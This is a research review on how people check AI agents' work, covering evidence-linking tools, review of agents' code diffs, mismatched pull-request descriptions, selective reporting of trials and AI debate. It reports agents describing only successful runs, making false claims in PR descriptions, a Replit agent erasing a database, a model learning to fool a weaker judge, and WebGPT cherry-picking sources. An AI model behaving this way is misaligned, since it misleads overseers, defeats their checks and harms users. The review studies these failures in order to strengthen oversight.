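The best test of such links with people had only fourteen participants. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built a tool that uses a language model to select the web pages behind an agent's answer. The tool opens each page as the agent left it, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. Each participant checked four answers with the tool and four with an ordinary chat interface that had source links. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could see a list of the agent's actions in both interfaces.

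| Measure | Ordinary interface | Highlighted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant's final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The tool clearly saved time, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants corrected 19 of 28 answers with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were right.

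The tool can also select the wrong evidence. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as relevant, and 80% of the pages it selected were among them. An evaluator who looks only at the selected pages will miss an error that appears only on the others. An empty list of evidence pages can be informative. One agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its general knowledge, and an empty list would have made that obvious.

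For longer technical work, *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) connects each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one of its two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that the tests had passed. The links showed that the agent had run tests before and after fixing how the function handled missing data, and showed which behaviour each run had covered. Software copies the underlying records, but a model connects them, and Kim and colleagues warn that these connections can be incomplete or wrong. They did not test whether the links help people find errors.

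Requiring evidence doesn't necessarily slow an agent down. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) compared five policies for attaching evidence to an agent's claims, including one that attached none. An "evidence-aware" policy had the highest task success rate, at 73%, and used the fewest calls and the least time.

A correct link can still lead to a misleading log entry. Suppose a search tool searches only the first 100 files of a project and returns "No matches found". The agent reports that the project contains no passwords, and an evaluator who follows the link finds an entry that seems to confirm it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this kind of problem by changing the wording of tool results but not the results themselves. With clear wording, agents made far fewer unsupported claims about how much a tool had covered, and AI verifiers rejected false answers that they had accepted under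 the misleading wording. Developers should therefore make each tool's output include what was searched and where the search stopped, for example "No matches in the first 100 of 240 files".

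## Reviewing code changes through diffs

When an agent's work is code, evaluators can read the work itself, usually as a diff, instead of a summary. A diff is good evidence of which lines changed but much weaker evidence that the change is correct, because correctness often depends on things the diff leaves out.

Suppose a gym's billing program adds up every entry on a member's account, including cancelled charges and refunds. The gym asks an agent to make the program add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent submits this diff, in which a plus sign marks each new line:

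```diff
 def member_total(entries):
     total = 0
     for entry in entries:
+        if entry.status in ("cancelled", "refunded"):
+            continue
         total += entry.amount
     return total
```

The new lines skip cancelled charges and refunds, but refunds should be subtracted. If a member pays $50 and gets it back, the account contains a $50 charge and a $50 refund, so the total should be $0. The new code returns $50 because it skips the refund. Skipping refunds looks reasonable, since a gym shouldn't bill people for money it has returned. An evaluator can notice that no line subtracts them by comparing the diff with the gym's request, since the diff alone doesn't show that the gym asked for this subtraction.

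Unchanged code can also determine whether a change is right. If another part of the program already subtracts refunds before it prints the bill, the agent was right to skip them here. A diff normally includes only a few lines around each change, so the evaluator would have to open the other file to find out.

A diff also covers only tracked files, the ones whose history the project's version control software records. If the agent tested its new function on the gym's live database and damaged the records, the diff would not show the damage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions a real case in which a coding agent from Replit erased a database.

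### Why people miss defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice a defect like the one in the gym's program. Thirty-six people who knew Python each worked through six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it failed the checks and came with a comment that explained the problem. Participants needed a passing result before they could hand in their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

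Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. Even when they failed, they were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed cases (79%). The researchers traced how far each participant got.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
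| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants who missed a defect had done some extra checking, but their checks could not have revealed it. In one of the silent defects, the code treated refunds as cancellations, as the gym's program does. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose that mistake, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

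The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes because it used `<=` where it needed `<`. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

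After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they interpreted the results better.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Over the whole study, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

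These participants could edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the task description, which is more than many diff reviewers can do. Of the 28 fixes, 26 followed a check aimed at a specific requirement, and at most two came from reading the code alone. Someone reading a diff in a browser has to download the change before they can run such a check, so they would probably miss more of these defects. But professional reviewers may know the project well and have more at stake, whereas one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. The safest lesson for diff review is that a reviewer can be confident and make many checks without testing the right thing.

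### How developers review agents' code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. One described reviewing an agent's diff much like a colleague's, looking first at the overall change, then at the most important parts, then at the details. Another read and approved every line because other people would make decisions that relied on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Participants admitted to checking code for prototypes much less.

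Participants found agents' code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent quite some time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. When a developer asked the agent to fix one problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so the developer felt obliged to review everything again. A second diff showing what had changed since the developer's last review would reduce that repetition.

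Many participants saved time with shortcuts. They assumed that the code was right if it passed the tests, or that the agent had followed its plan. They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and they trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. Someone reviewing the gym's program this way could miss that refunds don't work, because the plan might include "handle refunds and cancellations" and the tests would still pass if they covered only cancellations.

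In surveys, developers describe themselves as more cautious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly reports that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when the AI-written changes passed automatic checks and the work was routine.

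People's reports may differ from their behavior. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions. An organization that wants reviewers to reason through the critical cases should therefore ask them to record which cases they considered.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

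Reviewers of a pull request also read a description of the change, which a coding agent usually writes itself. Like an agent's final report, this description can contain false claims. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The study's software scored each description by comparing its length with the amount of changed code, the file types it mentioned with those that changed, and its wording with the kind of task.

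By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched the change poorly, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share is probably higher. In a sample of 600 descriptions that people had labelled, the software found only 55% of the mismatches, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. It would also probably miss the sentence "Refunds are now subtracted" in a description of the gym's change, because the length, file type and kind of task would all fit.

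Among 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched, the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a claim about a change that was not in the diff. Another 22.0% understated how much had changed, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. As with summaries, a reviewer has to look for each claim in the diff and each changed file in the description.

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with poor matches and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It produced 234 of the 406 poor matches, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. For the other four agents combined, the researchers' figures imply that maintainers accepted 62% of the poor matches and 82% of the rest. The overall gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that maintainers usually notice poor matches. They may have noticed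 many of the ones they accepted and considered the code good enough, but the figures don't show this.

Other research finds agents' descriptions broadly reasonable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to score how closely descriptions matched their diffs, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's. These scores measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so one false sentence would barely affect them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual steps of a change well but were worse than people at summarizing the whole pull request, and most reviewers read that summary first.

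### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR told them the changes had passed tests, but they could not see the projects' usual automatic checks, so they had to judge mainly from the code.

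METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them, which shows how much verdicts on the same change can vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection did not always mean the code was faulty. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in 2025, so current agents may do much better.

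AI reviewers can help find defects, but their verdicts don't always reflect the defects they find. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes. At one effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A person who read only the verdict in those 16 reviews would have missed a correct warning in the text below it.

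### The size and order of a change

Many reviewers use the size of a change to decide how far to trust it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.7% of respondents said that size influenced their initial trust in AI-written pull requests, compared with 45.0% for human-written ones. They have some reason to consider size, since *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites evidence that reviews of larger pull requests are less effective. In the experiment with 385 developers, people also accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

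Small code changes can also be low quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Half of them changed 37 lines or fewer. The number opened per month rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, although two projects account for 42% of the total.

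Whether a reviewer can keep the whole change in mind matters more than the number of lines. An agent that renames a function throughout a project may alter 400 lines, and a `<` changed to `<=` is easy to miss among them. The agent should submit the renaming separately, so that reviewers can skim it and read the change in behaviour closely. Software can also flag a pull request that touches unexpected files or exceeds a size limit.

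The order of the files also affects what reviewers find. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the last file shown. If half of reviewers would otherwise find a defect, only about 26% would find it in the last file. Most participants did not believe the order had affected them, so telling reviewers to concentrate on the later files may not be enough.

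Many review tools list files alphabetically, regardless of risk. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, studied reviews of a large commercial program and found that listing the files with the most changes first was better at moving those that needed the most attention toward the top. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that another order led to 23% more comments in a test with 29 expert reviewers. More comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers found more defects, and the file with the most changes is not always the riskiest. In the gym's project, two changed lines in the billing code should come before 300 new lines of help text.

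### What to show with the diff

The evidence that a diff lacks has to come from elsewhere.

| Evidence to add | What it should contain | What it could reveal in the gym's project |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | The original request, with each part linked to the code and test that fulfil it | No code or test subtracts refunds |
| Test runs recorded by software | The command, the exact version of the code, the results and any skipped tests | The agent edited the code after its last test run |
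| Changes to tests, in a separate view | Deleted tests, new tests and altered expected results | The agent removed a test for refunds |
| Effects outside the project's files | Database changes, installed packages, messages sent and altered settings | The agent ran the new code on real accounts |

The requirement should come from the person who made the request. If the agent restates it as "exclude refunds and cancellations", the faulty diff will appear to do what the gym wanted. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should also highlight requirements that no test covers. One of their participants found a defect after noticing that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters.

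Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend showing the intent behind a change and proposed tests in the diff tool itself. Reviewers then need to know whether an agent's tests are any good. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful check from a coding benchmark by the AI company Cognition. The benchmark automatically runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on both versions does not show that the agent fixed anything.

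The check can miss a test that expects the wrong result. Suppose the agent adds a test to the gym's program with a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, and sets the expected total to $50. The old code adds both amounts and returns $100, so the test fails, as the check requires. The new code returns $50, so the test passes, but the member actually owes nothing. To catch the error, a person has to compare the expected result with the requirement, or the gym has to write down the correct totals for a few accounts before the agent starts.

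## Guarding against selective presentation of evidence

An agent's report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true and links to a genuine log entry. Suppose a developer asks an agent whether a new method makes a program faster. The agent runs 20 independent trials and reports only the best, which shows an improvement at the 5% significance level. A useless method would do this well in only 5% of trials, but the agent had 20 chances. For a useless method, the probability of at least one such result is

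1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An evaluator who follows the link will find a real trial with real measurements, but no sign of the other 19 trials.

A reported success is weaker evidence if the agent ran many trials and reported only the best. Suppose a useful method reaches significance in 80% of trials and a useless one in 5%, and the evaluator starts out thinking the method is equally likely to be either. If the agent ran one trial and it succeeded, that result is 16 times as likely with a useful method, so the evaluator should be 94% sure that the method works. If the agent ran 20 trials and reported only the best, the report could read the same, but a useless method would have produced at least one success 64% of the time, and a useful method almost always. The evaluator should then be only 61% sure.

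Software tests can also mislead in this way if their results vary from run to run. If a fault makes a test fail 70% of the time and the agent reruns the test until it passes, it has an 83% chance of getting a pass within five runs. A report that the test passes would then be true only of the last run. An agent that keeps trying until something works and then describes only what worked has selected its evidence, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

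### When silence counts against the presenter

An evaluator can sometimes overcome selective presentation by assuming the worst about any missing evidence. Grossman and, independently, Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, worked this out in 1981. The usual example is a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer, but the argument also applies to an agent with a test report.

Suppose an agent's code is equally likely to pass 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a set of tests. The agent can show or withhold the test report but cannot forge it, and it tries to get the highest rating it can from the evaluator. If the evaluator treated a missing report as average, at 50%, agents with 75% or 100% would show theirs. A missing report would then mean 0%, 25% or 50%, which average 25%, so an agent with 50% would also show its report. That leaves 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%, so an agent with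 25% would show its report too. Only an agent with 0% gains nothing by showing its report, so the evaluator can treat a missing report as 0%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes this as the "unraveling" argument.

Full disclosure depends on several conditions. The agent must lose nothing by showing the report, and the report must be truthful. In markets, truthfulness requires strong enough laws against fraud, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. The agent also has to know what the evaluator wants. *Silence is Safest* concerns audiences whose preferences are uncertain. An agent that doesn't know whether the evaluator cares more about speed or memory use might withhold both figures.

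For AI oversight, the most important condition is that the evaluator knows the evidence exists. Suppose the test program crashes half the time, whatever the quality of the code, and the evaluator can't tell a crash from a withheld report. In 100 runs there are 50 crashes, where the code would have passed 50% of the tests on average. If agents with 0% and 25% also stay silent, they add ten runs each, and the average behind a missing report is

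(50 × 50 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 25)/70 ≈ 39%.

Agents with 0% or 25% therefore do better by hiding among the crashes, and only those with 50% or more show their reports.

Suppose an agent runs 20 trials and reports only one, a success. An evaluator who doesn't know how many trials there were can't count the unreported ones as failures. If a software log shows all 20, the evaluator can treat the other 19 as failures and see that the result is no better than chance, since a useless method with a 5% chance of success per trial would average one success in 20.

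### When the presenter chooses the test

Even full disclosure does not prevent selective presentation if the presenter decides what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any kind of investigation but must report the result honestly.

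Out of 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, and so infers a 50% chance of guilt from an incriminating result. At 50% the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the example assumes a conviction. A prosecutor who didn't want to rely on that assumption could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.

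| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty, and makes no error of reasoning. The investigation does not help the judge, since acquitting everyone would produce just as many correct verdicts.

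A coding agent that writes its own tests is in the prosecutor's position. If 30 of its 100 changes are correct, and its tests pass all of those and 30 of the faulty ones, a reviewer who approves any change at least 50% likely to be correct will approve 60 changes, even though the agent has reported every test result. If the reviewer instead requires a likelihood of at least 90%, the agent can get at most 33 changes approved, 3 of them faulty, because the 30 correct changes must make up at least 90% of the total.

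The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before knowing how it will turn out. Requiring an agent to choose its test in advance would likewise prevent it from picking the best of 20 results, but it could still choose a weak test. Someone other than the agent has to choose the test or at least judge whether it is demanding enough.

### Adding a presenter for the other side

Another remedy is to have an opponent present what the first presenter left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

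"AI safety via debate" tested debate between two AIs on pictures of handwritten digits. The two debaters were search programs that could see the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Neither could fake a pixel, but both could choose pixels that favoured their claim. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine possible lies would have worked. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

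The dishonest debater had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rules also limited debaters to revealing pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. This probably explains why the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. An evaluator should therefore have presenters state their claim before they choose evidence for it, and let them show that something is absent.

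The first success with human judges on a realistic task came five years later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered questions from QuALITY without being able to read the stories. They relied on human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, who could quote short passages that the software highlighted as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after hearing two opposing debaters, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions.

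Single advisers revealed more of the story than pairs of debaters did (5.8% versus 3.5%), so the judges had genuine evidence but lacked the passages they needed. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge could not get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time with two debaters and 78% with one adviser. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one adviser.

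The setup included a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with a check like this, because without one a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. A verified quotation can still be misleading. If a debater quotes a character's lie, the tool will verify it, and the opponent has to supply the passage that exposes it. Judges in these debates most often reached wrong verdicts because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

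### Debate since 2025

In both QuALITY studies, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Many real evaluations have no such information gap, and debate has done less well without one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that debate in these cases has no significant advantage over asking a weak AI judge the question directly.

Two studies tested people on subjects they already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater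 and adviser. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the judges' accuracy beforehand in brackets where the researchers measured it.

| Study | Presenters | Two opposing sides | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% (63.2%) | 60.0% (61.4%) |
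| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% (41.3%) | 48.8% (51.3%) |

Debate did better in four of the five rows. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which often repeated quotations it had already used and was poor at defending wrong answers. The single adviser is a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time, and most real assistants are wrong less often. The COVID-19 result is an average across two groups. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant.

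Judges in the study by Carro and colleagues ended only a little above the 50% they would have got by guessing. Their gain looks large because they began below chance. Grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the case among themselves added nothing. Among AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, though the decline was not significant.

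Presenters can also sway a judge without changing the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides had to stick to the facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies, or exploit people's attachment to what they heard first. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result shows that people are vulnerable but doesn't measure how much ordinary debaters would gain. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

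A system trained to win debates may discover such techniques on its own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. But in early experiments the critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the benefit depended on limiting them to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. However, some valid criticisms cannot be made in 150 words.

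Opposing presenters may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Arguments too long to refute

The honest side in a debate can expose a flaw only if it can find one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dishonest side can prevent this by breaking an easy question into many difficult subclaims. The honest side may know that at least one subclaim is false but be unable to work out which. A judge who expects it to name the error will then decide for the dishonest side. This obfuscated arguments problem arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

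In their solution, the first side, called the prover, still divides its argument into subclaims, but the second side, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout. The prover cannot identify an unreasonable one, so the estimator wins without having found the flaw.

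This method also rejects some correct arguments. If an argument needs all of its 100 independent steps to be true, its conclusion is 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. No human judge could reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99%, but the verdict depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only if the prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. They corrected their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. The work is mathematical and includes no test with people.

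Reviewers can apply the same principle without running a debate. If an agent submits a 40-step justification for deleting a database, a reviewer who finds no error in it still has no good reason to approve the deletion. The agent should have to provide a shorter argument, or one with separate lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others.

### Quotations and search results

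Evaluators often see only an answer and its sources, with no opposing presenter. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and support its answers with quotations. Raters then judged how well the quotations supported each claim. This is much easier than judging whether a claim is true, and it makes raters agree more often. But the researchers warned that their procedure rewarded the model for cherry-picking sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources did not reflect the evidence fairly.

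Nakano and colleagues already saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would lead to success, it answered that the power of thought could make wishes come true. A rater who checks only whether the source supports the answer could approve it. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Raters can also ask for evidence on both sides, although a model trained to win approval may choose weak evidence against its own answer.

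The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues indicates which kinds of evidence help when the assistant is checking somebody else's claim. It compared nine forms of AI help with no help. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that improved it significantly.

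The improvement came from sentences the AI had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of those sentences, but they relied on the AI too much where it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the gain. Search results without selected quotations did not help. Neither did a short debate, in which raters saw one AI analysis arguing the sentence was accurate and another arguing it was not. Raters may have ignored both.

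Selecting quotations therefore helped here, perhaps because the assistant was not arguing for an answer of its own. But the benefit disappeared as practice raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, showing raters the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

Other research suggests that such gains are hard to reproduce. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining unaided human judgments with an AI's answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, which left little to gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which judges were hard to help after they had seen output from an AI that was usually right.

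### Choosing evidence that the presenter cannot control

The operator should decide before the run which evidence the evaluator will see. For the 20 trials, the rule could be to report the average of all of them. For an agent that shops online, it could be to save a screenshot before every payment and another of the order page afterwards. The agent should not write the rule, because it could choose one that makes its work look better, just as the prosecutor could choose an investigation that makes a conviction more likely.

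In exploratory work, nobody can specify every trial in advance. The agent can still choose its best method freely, as long as it tests that method once more on new data and reports the result whatever it is. A useless method has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result in the first 20 trials, but only a 5% chance of repeating it on the new data, so it passes both stages about 3% of the time.

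Software should count the attempts, including those that the agent abandoned, ran in an earlier session or gave to a subagent. An evaluator who knows the number can adjust the standard. With 20 trials, requiring significance at the 0.25% level instead of 5% keeps the chance of a false success at

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Requiring every failure to appear in the report gives the agent a reason to run fewer tests. The operator should also set a minimum number of tests and count each missing test as a failure.

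Evaluators should see some evidence selected at random. If 5 of an agent's 20 runs failed and its report mentions none of them, an evaluator who opens 4 of the 20 at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one failure. Software should pick the sample after the runs have ended, so that the agent cannot prepare those runs for inspection.

Finally, evaluators need to be able to ask for more evidence, and they should be able to get it directly from the record as well as from the agent. In the study by Michael and colleagues, questioning a dishonest adviser often failed to produce the key passage. Khan and colleagues found that judges were no more accurate when they could question the two debaters. An evaluator with access to the full log can look for the other 19 trials without the agent's cooperation.

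Evaluators who can look at evidence outside the agent's selection may not do so if they feel ready to decide. Michael and colleagues studied human debates and found that in a quarter of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A review tool could require evaluators to open at least one item outside the agent's selection before they approve its work. Some would probably open whichever item was quickest to dismiss, so the tool should choose the item at random.

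## Arranging the evidence on the screen

Evaluators who can open the full record still have to find the failure in it, and most of the record doesn't help. To develop HANSEL, a tool that highlights the web pages behind an agent's answer, Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 runs by hand. The agents took about 12 steps per run, but only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. In the rest, the agents loaded home pages, scrolled, or followed leads that turned up nothing useful. The layout affects how quickly evaluators find the steps that matter, and a bad layout can make a wrong answer look right.

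### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The best evidence on layout comes from the three Microsoft studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with twelve participants. The first used Magentic-UI's normal layout, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, a participant accepted a wrong pizza order. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

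In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using three new layouts:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation layout explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met. Below them, it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

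The researchers made all three by hand, and participants could always open the full record.

| Layout | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each layout had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent the most time on the specification and went back to the full record eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra checking.

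### Trusting a process that looks reasonable

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Others accepted an answer because the screen showed some evidence for every criterion they could think of, or checked only one of the screenshots supporting a claim.

A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because agents often make mistakes while following a sensible plan. In one of HANSEL's examples, an agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It searched a rental site, applied the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a different city. A flowchart of "search, filter, sort" would look the same for either city. Suppose the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. The total variation distance is then only 0.10, and an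 evaluator who rejects every run with an odd process catches 15% of the errors.

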